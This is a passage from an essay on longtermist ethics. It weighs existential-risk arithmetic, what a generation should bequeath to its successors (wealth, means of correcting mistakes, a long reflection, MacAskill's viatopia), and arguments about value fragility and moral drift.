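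A generation that eliminates the risk of extinction in its own century adds one century to the value of the future if its successors face the same risk it originally did. This is true whatever the risk per century. At 20%, the future is worth 4 centuries, and removing this century's risk makes it worth 5. At 0.1%, removing this century's risk raises the value from 999 centuries to 1,000. Completely protecting the next N centuries adds only N centuries.

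Thorstad's *High risk, low reward*, the later version of his paper, uses this result against people who think that existential risk is very high and that reducing it has astronomical value. A high risk this century makes disaster easier to prevent, but if later centuries are just as dangerous, there is less future to save. In this model the two effects cancel exactly. Even cutting every century's risk by 90%, from 20% to 2%, adds only 45 centuries. Thorstad grants that one more century of human life would be an enormous benefit by any ordinary standard, but it is far smaller than the millions of years that longtermists usually have in mind.

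### Successors who halve the risk

Removing this century's risk rescues everything that would have been lost if the disaster had happened. If r₁ is this century's risk and F is the expected value of all the centuries after it, given that humanity reaches them, the gain is:

Gain = r₁ × (1 + F)

With a constant risk of 10%, F is 9 and the gain is 0.1 × 10 = 1. If successors hold the risk at 5% from the next century on, F rises to 19 and the gain doubles to 2, even though the present generation does the same work.

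Now let successors halve the risk each century, so that it runs 10%, 5%, 2.5%, 1.25% and so on. The chance of surviving all of it is 0.9 × 0.95 × 0.975 × 0.9875 × …, which settles at about 81%. If the present generation removes the first century's risk and the later risks stay as they were, the 0.9 drops out of the product and the chance becomes 0.81/0.9, or about 90%. Those nine percentage points apply to every later century. If the future can last at most a million years, or 10,000 centuries, the expected values are:

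| | Later risk stays at 10% a century | Successors halve the risk each century |
|---|---|---|
| Present does nothing | 9 | 8,130 |
| Present removes this century's risk | 10 | 9,033 |

The same safety work adds 1 century in the first column and about 903 centuries in the second. It increases the value of the future by a ninth in both columns, but that value is much larger to begin with in the second. Present safety work and successors' capacity are therefore what economists call complements, meaning that having one makes the other more valuable. Preventing a disaster now is worth most when successors will go on to prevent others.

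Successors might instead become more reckless, so that the risk of extinction doubles each century from 10% to 20%, 40% and 80%, then reaches 100%. The whole future is then worth about 2.1 centuries, and removing this century's risk adds only about a quarter of a century.

How the present generation makes itself safe also matters. An authority could remove this century's risk but might leave successors unable to reform it, facing a 10% risk in every later century. If successors would otherwise be certain to halve the risk each century, the authority is worth having only if its chance of blocking them is below about 10%. A measure that removed today's risk completely but always blocked later improvement would reduce the value of the future from 8,130 to 10.

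### How far and how fast the risk has to fall

These numbers are large only if the risk falls quickly. If successors halve it only once every ten centuries, the chance of long-run survival drops from 81% to about 13%, and removing the first century's risk adds only 1.4 percentage points. Thorstad finds the same pattern in a model of the "time of perils", the hypothesis that existential risk is high now but will drop to a low level if humanity gets through the next few centuries. He sets the risk at 20% a century during the perils and 0.1% afterwards. In this model, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth 16 centuries if the perils last two centuries, 2.8 if they last ten, and 0.1 if they last fifty.

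The risk also has to fall very low. *The Value of Existential Risk Mitigation*, a report by Muñoz Morán for the research organisation Rethink Priorities, models a risk that declines towards a floor. If successors halve the risk each century until it reaches the floor, removing this century's risk adds about 91 centuries when the floor is 0.1% and about 9 when it is 1%.

Muñoz Morán shows that, in the cases he models, the expected value of an endless future stays finite if the risk settles above zero. He notes that the proof fails if the risk decays to zero, which is why the table needs an end date. In his simulations, even the low-risk periods carry a yearly risk of 1 in 10,000. A commenter in the forum discussion *Why are these expected values finite even in the limit?* points out that this leaves a chance of about 10⁻⁴³ of surviving another million years, and objects that it amounts to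 assuming that no technological civilisation can last. The objection seems right, but it doesn't show that the risk will fall any lower. Whether 1 in 10,000 is cautious or far too pessimistic depends on how good successors become at handling dangers nobody has thought of yet.

### Whether successors would be the cause

The arithmetic is the same whatever makes the risk fall. If the risk would fall regardless of what the present generation passed on, preventing a disaster now would still add 903 centuries, but special efforts to improve successors' judgement might add almost nothing.

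The economist Leopold Aschenbrenner's model offers one such route. In it, as societies grow richer, they gain less from each extra bit of consumption and have more to lose, so they move labour and research into safety. Under some conditions this drives existential risk towards zero. Successors would inherit their wealth, but ordinary economic growth would supply it. Thorstad considers this among the best arguments for the time of perils but still doubts it. In the model, consumption causes the risk, whereas most people who think existential risk is high blame new technology, such as engineered diseases. Safety research can create dangers too, since a device that deflects asteroids away from Earth could also send them towards it. The result also requires societies to spend the right amount on safety, but each country would rather leave the expense to others.

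Settling other planets would protect humanity from a single asteroid or supervolcano, but Ord puts the total existential risk over the next century at 1 in 6 and the risk from all natural causes at only 1 in 10,000. Thorstad doubts that a few colonies on Mars would help much against most of the remaining risk.

Thorstad is just as doubtful that greater wisdom would be enough, and this is the route that matters most for investment in successors. Ord hopes that humanity as a whole will become more patient and united. Thorstad replies that if the world united, a country with 5% of its people would see at most twenty times as much at stake in a global disaster, because it would count everyone rather than only its own citizens. He thinks this increase is far too small. Voters might also reject a government much more patient than they are. These objections show that nobody has yet explained how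 better judgement would reduce the risk nearly to zero, but they don't rule it out. Thorstad allows that several improvements together might be enough.

### Growing value and guessed numbers

Later centuries may also be worth more than this one. If the first century is worth 1, the second 2, the third 3 and so on, a constant 10% risk per century gives an expected value of 90. Removing this century's risk then adds 10 times the value of the first century, compared with 1 if every century were worth the same. If value grows with the square of time, removing that risk adds 190. One generation could then do a great deal even if its successors never became safer, but the gain would still depend on those successors making each century better than the last.

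Thorstad points out that with growth, a high risk weakens the case for safety work even more, because most of the value lies in centuries that humanity probably won't reach. If growth is quadratic, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth 4.5 centuries at a risk of 20% and about 50,000 at a risk of 0.2%. The models also give every extra century of survival a positive value. If successors ran a cruel society, those centuries could have negative value, and preventing extinction would then make the future worse.

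Nobody knows the right numbers. Ord's 1 in 6 is a judgement about events that have never happened, and the halving is an assumption chosen to simplify the arithmetic. This uncertainty affects the long-run estimate. A comment on *The discount rate is not zero*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, applies a result by the climate economist Martin Weitzman. When the rate of loss is uncertain, the lowest plausible rate dominates the long-run average, because almost nothing is left after many generations at a higher rate. If the engineering school is equally likely to keep 90% or 99% in every generation, the expected amount left after a hundred generations is 18%, nearly all of it from the 99% case. Using the average retention rate of 94.5% would give 0.3%.

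The same reasoning applies to successors. Suppose there is a 10% chance that they will halve the risk each century and a 90% chance that the risk will stay at 10%. Removing this century's risk then adds 0.1 × 903 + 0.9 × 1, or about 91 centuries. This result doesn't depend on the tiny probabilities that trouble Tarsney, though if the chance of halving were one in a million, the gain would fall to almost exactly one century.

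Raising the chance from 10% to 11% that successors halve the risk would add about 81 centuries, nearly as much as removing this century's risk. If the risk could not fall below 0.1%, the two figures would shrink to about 8 and 10 centuries, so the comparison hardly changes. The comparison leaves out cost, which matters because the two kinds of work compete for the same money, even though each makes the other more valuable. Nobody has measured what either would take, though raising the chance by one percentage point may sound easier.

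## What successors would need to inherit

Anyone who wants successors to be better at lowering risk has to decide what to leave them. Writers have proposed wealth, ways of correcting mistakes, time to think, and a mixture of all three. One way to test each proposal is to imagine a society that inherited only that and ask what it would lack.

### Wealth in any form

In a 1991 lecture on sustainability, the economist Robert Solow argued that the present owes its successors the capacity to be as well off as people are today, rather than any particular object. Nobody knows what later people will want or what they will know how to make, so it would be odd to promise them a specific mine or stretch of forest.

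This view relies on substitution, which means making up for the loss of one kind of capital with more of another. Suppose the town behind the sea wall owns a quarry, and the gravel in it is worth £10 million after the cost of digging. If the town digs it all up and spends the money on fireworks, its successors are poorer. If it invests the money at 3%, they lose the quarry but receive £300,000 a year. The general principle, known to economists as the Solow–Hartwick rule, is that a society should reinvest what it earns by using up exhaustible resources. In *On Intergenerational Commitment, Weak Sustainability, and Safety*, the economist Alan Randall (2020) points out that, under the theory's assumptions, a society that reinvests too little cannot sustain its welfare, but following the rule does not guarantee that it will.

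Applying Solow's test requires adding up very different things. Economists use the term *inclusive wealth* for the total of natural, manufactured, financial, human, social and political capital, and accounts of this kind now cover more than 200 countries. The total depends on the prices the accountants choose. Replacing a salt marsh with a port worth £60 million raises the town's wealth by £20 million if they value the marsh at £40 million, but lowers it by £20 million if they value the marsh at £80 million. Randall notes that the accounting rules are partly arbitrary, so experts could disagree about whether the successors are richer.

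Supporters of *strong sustainability* reply that some losses can't be compensated for, because a resource might be essential to production, unique and highly valued, or liable to sudden collapse. The disagreement is partly about how manufactured and natural goods combine to produce wellbeing. If wellbeing is their sum, ten more units of manufactured goods make up for ten fewer units of natural ones. If it is their product, a society that loses 99% of its natural goods needs a hundred times as many manufactured goods to maintain its wellbeing, and no amount of manufactured goods can make up for losing all the natural ones.

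In *'Sustainable Development'*, Beckerman (1994) attacked both strong and weak sustainability. He called strong sustainability morally unacceptable if it overrides every other consideration, which would include relieving poverty today. He thought weak sustainability, Solow's kind, added nothing to the ordinary economic aim of maximising welfare. He also thought it irrational to insist that wellbeing never decline, because that rule would forbid welfare levels of 10, 20 and 19 over three generations but allow 10, 10 and 10.

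Few people defend the extreme version of strong sustainability, which would preserve every natural resource. Randall mentions that even the ecological economist Herman Daly, one of the best-known supporters of strong sustainability, thought this would be absurd. But there is no generally accepted rule for deciding which resources to preserve. Randall favours a compromise, "WS-plus", under which each generation passes on at least as much inclusive wealth as it received, including adequate stocks of a few critical resources.

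A simple model that Randall takes from Barfuss and colleagues (2018) helps show what makes a resource critical. People can exploit a resource hard, which pays well but may cause it to collapse, or gently, which pays less but is safe. Suppose, for illustration, that hard fishing earns the town 10 a year with a 10% yearly chance that the stock collapses, while gentle fishing earns 5. After a collapse the town catches nothing, but each year there is a 20% chance that the stock recovers. Over the long run the stock is healthy two-thirds of the time, so hard fishing averages about 6.7 a year and beats gentle fishing, provided the town can survive collapses that last five years on average. Randall argues that savings, trade and a variety of industries make collapses easier to survive, and so reduce the need for safety. But if the stock never recovers, hard fishing earns only about 100 in total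 on average, and gentle fishing earns more than that after twenty years.

A society that inherited only what Solow requires would be as well off as its predecessors, but it might have no way of discovering that it was doing something terrible. In principle, inclusive wealth covers courts, universities and a free press as human, social and political capital, but the accounts treat these as amounts that enough of something else could replace. More machinery does not help a society notice that it is using its machinery badly. Steering capacity is therefore a good candidate for Randall's short list of critical resources, even though the resources on his list are natural ones. Successors could also meet Solow's standard forever, by matching today's welfare, and never come near the best futures that Cotton-Barratt has in mind.

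### The means of correcting mistakes

The physicist David Deutsch suggests that the ability to notice and repair errors may matter more than anything else. In a passage from his book *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), as reproduced on the quotations website Quotewise, he asks whether the duty "not to destroy the means of correcting mistakes" might be the only moral imperative, with all other moral truths following from it.

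Deutsch takes much of his outlook from the philosopher Karl Popper, as reviewers for Physics Today and Times Higher Education both observe. Popper held that all human knowledge is fallible and grows when people propose explanations and look for errors in them. He applied the same idea to politics in *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945), where he suggested that people should ask how to arrange institutions so that bad rulers cannot do too much damage, instead of asking who ought to rule. On this view, elections are useful even if voters often choose badly, because they let people remove a government without bloodshed.

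This is why the ability to correct mistakes would matter more than any plan. Every plan contains mistakes its makers don't know about, or they would have fixed them. They also can't plan around discoveries nobody has made yet. A society with good means of correction can improve a poor plan, while a society without them, like the one that froze its laws, is stuck with the errors in even an excellent plan.

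Deutsch's view leads him to reject sustainability as a goal. Times Higher Education's reviewer says he contrasts open societies such as Athens, where criticism and innovation flourish, with closed ones such as Sparta, which suppress change. He counts Easter Island among the closed societies and disputes the broadcaster David Attenborough's account that a magnificent civilisation failed there because it destroyed its environment. According to an anonymous reader's notes on *The Beginning of Infinity*, Deutsch sees people as problem-solvers whose every solution brings a new problem. A society that tried only to stay as it was would eventually face a problem that its existing methods could not solve.

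However, a town that inherited only the means of correction might know exactly what was wrong with its wall but have no money to rebuild it. It might also be destroyed by its first serious mistake. In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord writes that humanity usually manages risk by trial and error, and that this does not work at all for existential risks because nobody is left to learn from the error. The economist Robin Hanson quotes the passage in *Long reflection is crazy bad idea* (2021).

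A third gap concerns what counts as a mistake. Cotton-Barratt's thoughtful paperclipper corrects its errors very efficiently, but to the paperclipper an error is whatever reduces the number of paperclips. Deutsch could answer that a society open to criticism would criticise its aims as well as its methods. That seems partly right, but the society's members also have to care about the criticism. It is also not obvious how other moral truths would follow from his single imperative. For example, torturing a hermit whom nobody will ever miss is wrong even though it leaves a society's universities and elections intact.

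### Time to think

If some mistakes are fatal or permanent, successors may need time to think before they act. The *long reflection* is a proposal to give them that time. A Global Priorities Institute research agenda, quoted in *Quotes about the long reflection* (MichaelA, 2020), describes it as a period of perhaps tens of thousands of years in which civilisation works out what is ultimately of value. Civilisation might do this before making an irreversible decision, such as whether to spread to the stars.

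Ord describes three phases for humanity. It would first reach existential security, a condition in which existential risk is low and stays low, then undertake the long reflection, and only afterwards set about achieving its potential. He thinks people need enough confidence in the broad shape of what they are aiming at before they take each bold step that might be permanent, but they don't need to agree on every detail. MacAskill has imagined ten billion people debating such questions for 10,000 years, which would be one part in 100,000 of humanity's future if humanity lasted a billion years.

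Hanson thinks the idea would require a dangerous amount of central control. He observes that most irreversible change comes from many small, local choices rather than from bold steps. These choices are correlated, and within a few decades they add up to changes that would be enormously expensive to reverse. Suppose families in the town move uphill one at a time, and then the school and the shops follow. Forty years later nobody can afford to reoccupy the harbour, though no one decided to abandon it. To keep that option open, the council would have had to control where every family lived.

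Ord hoped that existential security would need only the minimum of binding international rules required to stop one or two countries from endangering everyone. He warns that a world government with a single point of control could itself increase existential risk. Hanson replies that preventing a few exceptional disasters is far easier than preventing all practically irreversible change for centuries, and that any body able to do the second could fairly be called a world government. People living under it would also get used to a static world and might come to think it ideal. If ending the reflection required a strong consensus, a small group could veto ending it, and the regime might last forever. If twenty groups each held a veto and were each 90% likely to agree, all twenty would agree only about 12% of the time.

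Felix Stocker, on whom Hanson draws, adds in *Reflecting on the Long Reflection* that removing the danger of nuclear war might take a global government, but whether to have one is just the kind of question that people were supposed to reflect on first. The same goes for enhancing human intelligence so that people can reflect better. The pause would also be fragile, because whoever settled the galaxy first might gain a huge advantage. The more likely it seems that someone will break the pause, the less anyone else gains by waiting, so Stocker expects that only authoritarian institutions could maintain it. He considers whether powerful computers might shorten the reflection to a few days, but people would have to build them first and could make an irreversible mistake in the process.

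One reply is that reflection need not be a separate phase. The EA Forum's *Long reflection* entry suggests that, at every stage, reducing existential risk conflicts with keeping moral options open, so it may make little sense to finish one before starting the other. People would then reflect while ordinary life continued, and postpone only a few especially important decisions. In an interview recorded in February 2026 for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, MacAskill gives the example of a ban on settling other star systems before 2100. He thinks the first settlers might gain a lead that no one could overcome, and that humanity isn't yet ready to decide how to divide up space.

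This reply answers much of Hanson's objection. He allows that people might slow change in a few areas for a limited time, and a ban on interstellar settlement leaves families free to move uphill. But the reply also gives up much of what the long reflection was meant to achieve. The gradual changes Hanson describes would continue, and some of them would close off important options before anyone had considered them.

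Even a society that got 10,000 safe years might not use them well. Stocker recalls that Aristotle defended slavery in a society that depended on it, and suspects that the philosophers of a long reflection would defend whatever their own society depended on. A commenter on Hanson's post worries that the ideas that spread most easily would prevail, whether or not they were true. There may also be no single answer to find, so time alone might not bring the reflection to an end. Stocker cites the philosopher Isaiah Berlin's view that genuine goods can conflict, as classical and Christian ideals have for two thousand years.

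### MacAskill's mixture

MacAskill now treats the long reflection as one possible version of viatopia, a more general idea. In his January 2026 essay for Forethought, he compares humanity to adventurers lost in the wilderness. They may not know where they should go, but they know they should climb to higher ground, where they can see the terrain.

He contrasts this with two other attitudes. Utopians work out what an ideal society would look like and aim for it, and MacAskill objects that nearly every utopia since Plato's *Republic* has appalled later readers. Others solve the most urgent problems one by one without any larger vision, which Popper called "piecemeal engineering" and the futurist Kevin Kelly calls "protopianism". MacAskill admires much in this approach, but he expects superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than the best humans in every domain, to bring many huge problems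 at once. People would have to choose, for example, between speeding up AI to cure diseases and slowing it down to gain wisdom and security, and he thinks people cannot settle this from a list of urgent problems.

Popper favored piecemeal reform because someone who changes one thing at a time can tell which change went wrong. A piecemeal reformer could also argue that a shortage of wisdom is itself an urgent problem. In the town, the piecemeal council mends the leaking pumps, while the viatopian council mends them and also trains engineers. If the piecemeal council counts having too few engineers as a problem, the two councils will do much the same things. They differ most when an investment would relieve no present need.

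MacAskill's provisional list has two parts. The first is *societal primary goods*, which would benefit a society whatever future its people were aiming for. He suggests material abundance, scientific knowledge and technology, the ability to coordinate and so avoid war, the ability to gain from trade, and a very low risk of catastrophe. This part resembles Solow's bequest, with safety from catastrophe added.

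The second part covers conditions that help a society to steer. MacAskill wants a society to have open options, the motivation and ability to reflect, and enough stability to protect these conditions. He also wants public deliberation in which better arguments win over time, and ways of making decisions that help people realise what they value as fully as possible. Deutsch's means of correction would belong here, as would some of the purpose of the long reflection.

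A viatopia is by definition on track for a near-best future, so it is hard to say what one would lack. If a society had everything on the list and still went wrong, MacAskill could say that it had never been a viatopia. The list can be tested, but it leaves out who holds power. In his summary of the 80,000 Hours interview he conducted, Wiblin names this as one of the main questions that viatopia raises, along with when to make the major decisions. MacAskill favours spreading power widely. He thinks any single ruler would probably have the wrong moral outlook even after reflection, and would reflect less well without equals to argue with.

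Wiblin also points out that if lasting arrangements are easy to create, people can use them to fix an outcome as well as to protect an open process. If they are hard to create, nobody can fix an outcome, but the open process is insecure too. MacAskill accepts that this is a tension. He uses the term "lock-out" for locking in something deliberately open-ended. His examples include the ban on interstellar settlement and the United States Constitution, which at its best protects free speech and can adapt over time. Whether an arrangement counts as lock-out depends on what it does in practice, and a constitution that is too hard to amend could end up fixing an outcome.

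### Having options and choosing well

Two of the steering conditions, open options and the ability to choose well among them, are easy to confuse, but successors could have one without the other. Successors with a full rebuilding fund and empty land behind the wall could build almost anything, but they may choose badly if they are unreflective and nobody reads the tide gauges. Wise successors might know that the wall needs another metre but be too poor to buy the concrete.

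The value of each of the two conditions depends on the other, as a simple calculation shows. Suppose that each option has a value between 0 and 100, with every value equally likely. Successors who choose at random get 50 on average, however many options they have. Successors who always choose the best of n options get 100 × n/(n + 1) on average, which is 50 with one option, 67 with two, 91 with ten and 99 with a hundred. Choosing well therefore adds 49 points when there are a hundred options but nothing when there is only one.

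Extra options can even do harm. If one of the hundred is ruinous and each generation picks at random, each has a 1% chance of picking it. The chance that nobody has picked it after seventy generations is just under half. Rich successors with powerful technology may be in this position, whereas poor ones may lack the means to ruin anything on that scale.

Given enough time, wise successors seem more likely to become rich than rich ones are to become wise. Wise people can save, and at 3% growth a year their income would quadruple in about 47 years. Rich people could pay for research into their own mistakes, but unreflective ones see no reason to. The wise lose this advantage if the sea comes over the wall in year ten. They can also lose it in what Randall calls a poverty trap, where the cautious policy brings in little more than they need to survive. They then have almost nothing to save, and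 a gamble that could destroy the fishery starts to look tempting. A bequest to wise successors therefore has to include enough wealth to keep them out of this trap.

### Whether the list can be neutral

MacAskill presents viatopia as a good position for society to be in, whatever the best future turns out to be. A critic could object that any list of good conditions for reflection already favors some ways of life over others. Communities that believe a sacred text has settled how people should live would not welcome an institution that encouraged their children to reconsider it. Even if the better argument always won, they might see open debate as a way of losing their children to clever outsiders. If the critic is right, viatopia is itself a kind of utopia, based on the view that everyone should question how to live.

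The natural reply comes from the political philosopher John Rawls, from whom MacAskill borrows the idea of primary goods. *Artificial Persons* (2026), a paper that applies Rawls's theory to artificial agents, lists his primary goods as basic rights and liberties, freedom of movement and choice of work, the powers of office or authority, money, and the social conditions that support self-respect. These count as primary goods because they can advance people's conceptions of the good. A merchant and a missionary disagree about how to live, but both can use money and freedom of movement. Similarly, a society should be able to value knowledge and safety without first deciding what they are for.

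This reply works fairly well for MacAskill's societal primary goods, since nearly anyone with plans for the future wants to avoid catastrophe and war. But goods that are useful for every purpose can still help some people more than others, and so give them more power over the rest. Doubling humanity's resources does little for people who want to live quietly in one valley, but it lets people who want to fill the galaxy settle twice as much of it, and they may take the valley too.

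The reply works much less well for the steering conditions. A dictator who is certain of his aims wants abundance and technology, but he doesn't want his subjects to reflect on their values or keep other futures open. MacAskill lists these conditions separately from the societal primary goods, so he doesn't have to claim that everyone would want them. But they most distinguish viatopia from mere wealth and safety, whereas the goods that almost everybody can accept would be just as useful to a thoughtful paperclipper.

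A better defence of the steering conditions gives up complete neutrality. People who think they might be wrong about what matters have a reason to want successors who can find out, and to keep open the futures they would prefer if they learned they were wrong. This is a substantive commitment that someone certain of her values can reject, but it rules out far less than a utopia does. Religious believers, socialists and libertarians of many kinds could accept it if they allow for some chance of error, whereas a plan for any one group's ideal society would exclude the other two.

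Neutral goods carry their own risk. In the 80,000 Hours interview, MacAskill worries that very different civilisations, looking for something they might agree to fund together, would settle on things like knowledge and survival, which are useful for almost any purpose and which people often come to value for their own sake. If happiness is what really matters, for example, the civilisations would have spent their resources on means and neglected the end, which he calls a terrible shame. A society that adopted the societal primary goods as its common aim could make the same mistake.

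In a comment on viatopia, Charbel Raphael doubts that any single framework is enough. He would combine local experiments with different ways of living, a budget for urgent problems, and viatopia as a shared culture that motivates people without dictating where they end up. He thinks the shared culture is the hardest part, because shared values usually emerge from history rather than design. Still, he believes the United Nations Charter brought countries into some agreement without making them uniform. A town council, for example, can write rules for public debate into law this year, but it has no comparable way to make the next generation want to listen to one another.

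## Whether successors would use their freedom well

People who listen to one another can still agree on something terrible. Suppose the next generation behind the sea wall is rich, well trained and quick to notice mistakes, but no longer cares about the families in the low streets by the harbour. It would skilfully protect the hill and let the harbour flood, and better engineers would only help it do so more cheaply. Writers disagree about how likely successors are to aim at something good, and about how precisely they must aim at it for the future to go well.

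### Losing a single value

In *Value is Fragile* (2009), Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of artificial intelligence, argues that the future will contain almost nothing of worth unless the goals that shape it inherit, reliably and in detail, human morals and "metamorals" (the standards people use to revise their morals). He would welcome a galaxy full of strange successors whose pleasures he couldn't share, as long as an unbroken chain of human morals and metamorals led to them.

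Yudkowsky's main example is a mind that has nearly every human value but lacks boredom, the desire not to do the same thing over and over. It works out the best experience available and replays it until the end of time. Yudkowsky thinks the result would be worthless, even if every other human value went into designing that experience. He also imagines a mind that enjoys the feeling of making discoveries without making any, and one that makes real discoveries but isn't conscious, so nobody enjoys them. He says he doesn't know whether the unconscious discoverer is possible.

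Yudkowsky argues that even an intelligent mind may not see endless repetition as a mistake, because it is a mistake only by a standard that the mind may lack. Some appetite for novelty helps with almost any goal, since trying ten restaurants is a good way to find the best one. But a mind without human boredom would then eat at the best one forever. Humans go on wanting variety for its own sake, and Yudkowsky thinks this comes from the particular way evolution built them, so other minds need not share it.

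This is why metamorals matter so much to him. To change human morals for the better rather than at random, people need some criterion of improvement, and he thinks that criterion exists only in human brains. Successors who lose a moral belief may recover it if they keep the criterion, but nothing in their world will lead them to restore the criterion itself once they lose it. A council that forgets about the harbour families can still change its mind if its members think unfairness is a reason to change a policy. If they no longer think so, they could hear every argument for the harbour and find them all irrelevant.

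Yudkowsky concludes that people must keep control of the future, but his examples support only a narrower claim. In each, a mind that has completely lost one value controls everything. They don't show that people who merely cared less about novelty would ruin the future. He claims that several such losses would each be fatal, not that every one would be, and he mostly defends this claim in other essays.

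### Whether other people's values are close enough

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith looks for a general argument that small differences in values do this much damage. The closest he finds is "extremal Goodhart", a version of Goodhart's law, which is roughly the idea that a measure becomes a bad guide once people try hard to maximise it. Suppose two councillors both want a pleasant town, but one mostly means a quiet town and the other a lively one. With a small budget, both would mend the pavements and plant trees, but with unlimited money one would build silent terraces and the other a permanent carnival. Their agreement about ordinary options is little evidence that they would agree about extreme ones. If the argument is right, the best possible town by one councillor's standard might be no better than a random town by the other's.

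Yudkowsky worries about artificial minds whose values are slightly wrong, but Carlsmith points out that the argument applies to humans too. Some of Carlsmith's friends would be content to repeat the best experience endlessly, or to live among wonderful illusions, so by Yudkowsky's examples they would destroy nearly everything of value. Classical utilitarians, who want as much happiness and as little suffering as possible, share much with negative utilitarians, who care above all about reducing suffering. But if they controlled the universe, classical utilitarians would fill it with bliss, while negative utilitarians might prefer it empty. Even two classical utilitarians might disagree about which kind of pleasure is best, and each would then see the other's ideal universe as mostly wasted.

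The same reasoning applies to one's own future self. A book, a love affair or a minor illness can slightly change what a person values. Someone who took the argument to its limit would be able to trust only her present self with the future.

Carlsmith is following the premises to see where they lead and doesn't hold this view himself. He thinks a great many people, even with absolute power, would create a far better future than one full of paperclips. One could also avoid the conclusion by supposing that human values converge when people reflect, but he calls that a convenient hypothesis that still needs defending.

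Carlsmith is also wary of assuming that a single agent will end up deciding everything. People have never all shared the same values, and they live together partly because nobody has had absolute power over the rest. If power stays divided, a successor with somewhat different values is one more party to bargain with. But a balance of power isn't enough to make the future good. If some agents want only staples and others want only thumbtacks, they may keep the peace and still produce nothing worth having. Carlsmith concludes that agents with good values need enough power to protect those values, but don't need to rule everyone else.

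A commenter on his essay argues that newcomers with different values don't always make the world worse for the people already in it. If they did, ordinary population growth would be bad for existing people too, because it reduces each person's share of power. Yet it is hard to believe that people would be better off in a world of 800 million than in one of 8 billion, since newcomers bring inventions and trade as well as rival aims. The commenter allows that the outcome depends on the newcomers, who might be warlike or band together against everyone else.

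So the fragility argument supports tight control of successors mainly when one successor is likely to control everything. A town council with absolute and permanent power needs almost perfect values, but far less perfect values can be enough if the council faces elections, courts and neighbouring towns.

### Values that have always changed

Robin Hanson, an economist who attacked the long reflection, thinks that people who fear successors with alien values mostly fear something that has happened throughout history. In his 2012 comment on *Intelligence Explosion*, a paper by Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon, he writes that human values have always changed, and have changed faster when human abilities grew faster. Many of the early changes were genetic, and most are now cultural. Because change is speeding up and people live at least as long as they used to, they now live through more of it.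 Older people therefore share the world with younger, more powerful people whose values they dislike. Hanson sees Muehlhauser and Salamon's fear of superior machines as an example of this.

Such change is usually called *value drift*, meaning change in what successors care about, as judged by those who came before. In *AI Fear Is Mostly Fear of Future*, Hanson argues that people should expect descendants to have "unaligned" values by default, even if no machine ever seizes power suddenly. The title of his post *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?* (2025) turns the fragility argument into a question. The post responds to a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, and Hanson paraphrases one of the book's premises as saying that knowing how evolution or training produced a mind tells you little about what it will want in new circumstances. Evolution produced human minds, so the premise seems to imply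 that what human descendants will want is also hard to predict.

Hanson is probably right that values would change a great deal even without artificial minds, so a generation that kept machines out of every important decision would still have successors it disliked. It is less clear that people should welcome such successors. In Quillette's *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* (2023), he calls future artificial minds literal descendants and says natural selection favours siding with one's descendants, however strange, over one's own generation. But natural selection favours whatever leaves more descendants, which can include cruelty, so the fact that it favours something isn't a moral reason to do it. If ordinary drift in values would eventually produce a worthless world, that is a reason to worry about drift as well as machines. Minds copied from human brains would start out with human values,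 but the builders of other artificial minds would have to find a way to put values into them, a difficulty raised in a LessWrong discussion of the 2012 comment.

It also matters which values change. In *Tales from the Drift Wars*, Frank Lantz recounts a debate in which Hanson's opponent says she wouldn't mind coming to enjoy different foods, but would mind losing the underlying wish to like what she eats. Hanson asks for a specific example, and when she suggests artificial minds that just want to make a profit, he replies that people already want that. Hanson argues that farming once pushed people towards obedience and hierarchy, and that growing wealth has let them drift partway back to foragers' values. He is most confident in predicting that descendants will be adapted to their circumstances. If so, values follow living conditions more than arguments, and successors who face bad conditions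 might adapt to them too well.

Hanson doesn't assume that change is improvement. In an interview on the podcast The Jim Rutt Show (*Transcript of EP 235*), he says that a large change in values usually ends a fight between factions. The winners then explain why everyone should be glad they won, and he asks how far anyone can trust their explanation.

### Abolition and the evidence of moral progress

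The abolition of slavery is perhaps the best reason to trust successors. Slavery had seemed normal to most societies for thousands of years. Britain's parliament banned the slave trade in 1807 and voted to end slavery in most of the empire in 1833, and by the end of the century nearly every country in the Americas had abolished it. If later generations regularly correct errors as large as this one, people today can leave many decisions to them.

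How much abolition proves depends on whether it was bound to happen, and historians disagree. Eric Williams argued in *Capitalism and Slavery* (1944) that Britain turned against slavery once its sugar colonies were in decline. Seymour Drescher replied in *Econocide* (1977) that the slave trade was still valuable to Britain when Parliament banned it. In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), MacAskill argues that abolition was contingent, meaning that it could easily not have happened. He draws on Christopher Leslie Brown, who traces the British campaign to the particular politics of the American Revolution. Someone who thinks abolition was more likely can point to Saint-Domingue, now Haiti, where enslaved people rose in 1791 and won their freedom independently of the British campaign.

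*Convergence and Compromise* notes that many of the countries that abolished slavery did so under British pressure. The number of countries that abolished it therefore doesn't settle whether societies reach the same moral conclusions independently.

Neither side of the dispute offers much comfort about the future. If a few campaigners made the difference, the next great wrong may not find its campaigners. If economic change did the work, successors will correct mistakes when it pays to, and perhaps not otherwise. MacAskill and Moorhouse give three possible explanations for the wider spread of liberal values:

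- One contingent wave of change happened to win. Had Germany won the Second World War, for example, modern values might be far more authoritarian.
- Industrial and post-industrial economies reward liberal and egalitarian views. That might stop once machines do all the work and human labour has no economic value.
- Global trade and the fear of war reward countries for conforming.

None of these gives much reason to expect further progress. A better reason would be that people have become wiser or readier to follow a good argument. MacAskill and Moorhouse don't rule this out, but they doubt that even a reliable cause of past progress would be enough to bring about the progress still needed. Many groups won their rights by protesting, striking and persuading others, but chickens can't do this, and people kill about 200 million of them a day. Future engineers might design digital minds that enjoy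 servitude and never complain about it, even if it is wrong.

Moral progress is also hard to judge because people today got their values from the history they are judging, so that history naturally seems to them to lead towards the right values. Suppose we represent a society's values over five generations by the numbers 0, 2, 1, 4 and 6, which change without any moral direction. The last generation, measuring each generation's distance from 6, gets 6, 4, 5, 2 and 0, and sees steady progress apart from one setback. The first generation, measuring from 0, would see an almost steady decline. Brauner and Grosse-Holz similarly note that people at every stage are likely to find their own values obviously correct.

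The yardstick problem weakens the evidence from abolition but doesn't eliminate it. Slave owners dreaded slavery for themselves and their children, and the people they enslaved objected at the time. Critics of slavery could therefore appeal to beliefs their opponents already held, such as the belief that it is terrible for one person to own another's children. That makes abolition look more like the correction of a mistake than a random change. Not every change in values can be supported by appealing to its opponents' beliefs, and some might be only because the winners choose which old beliefs to remember.

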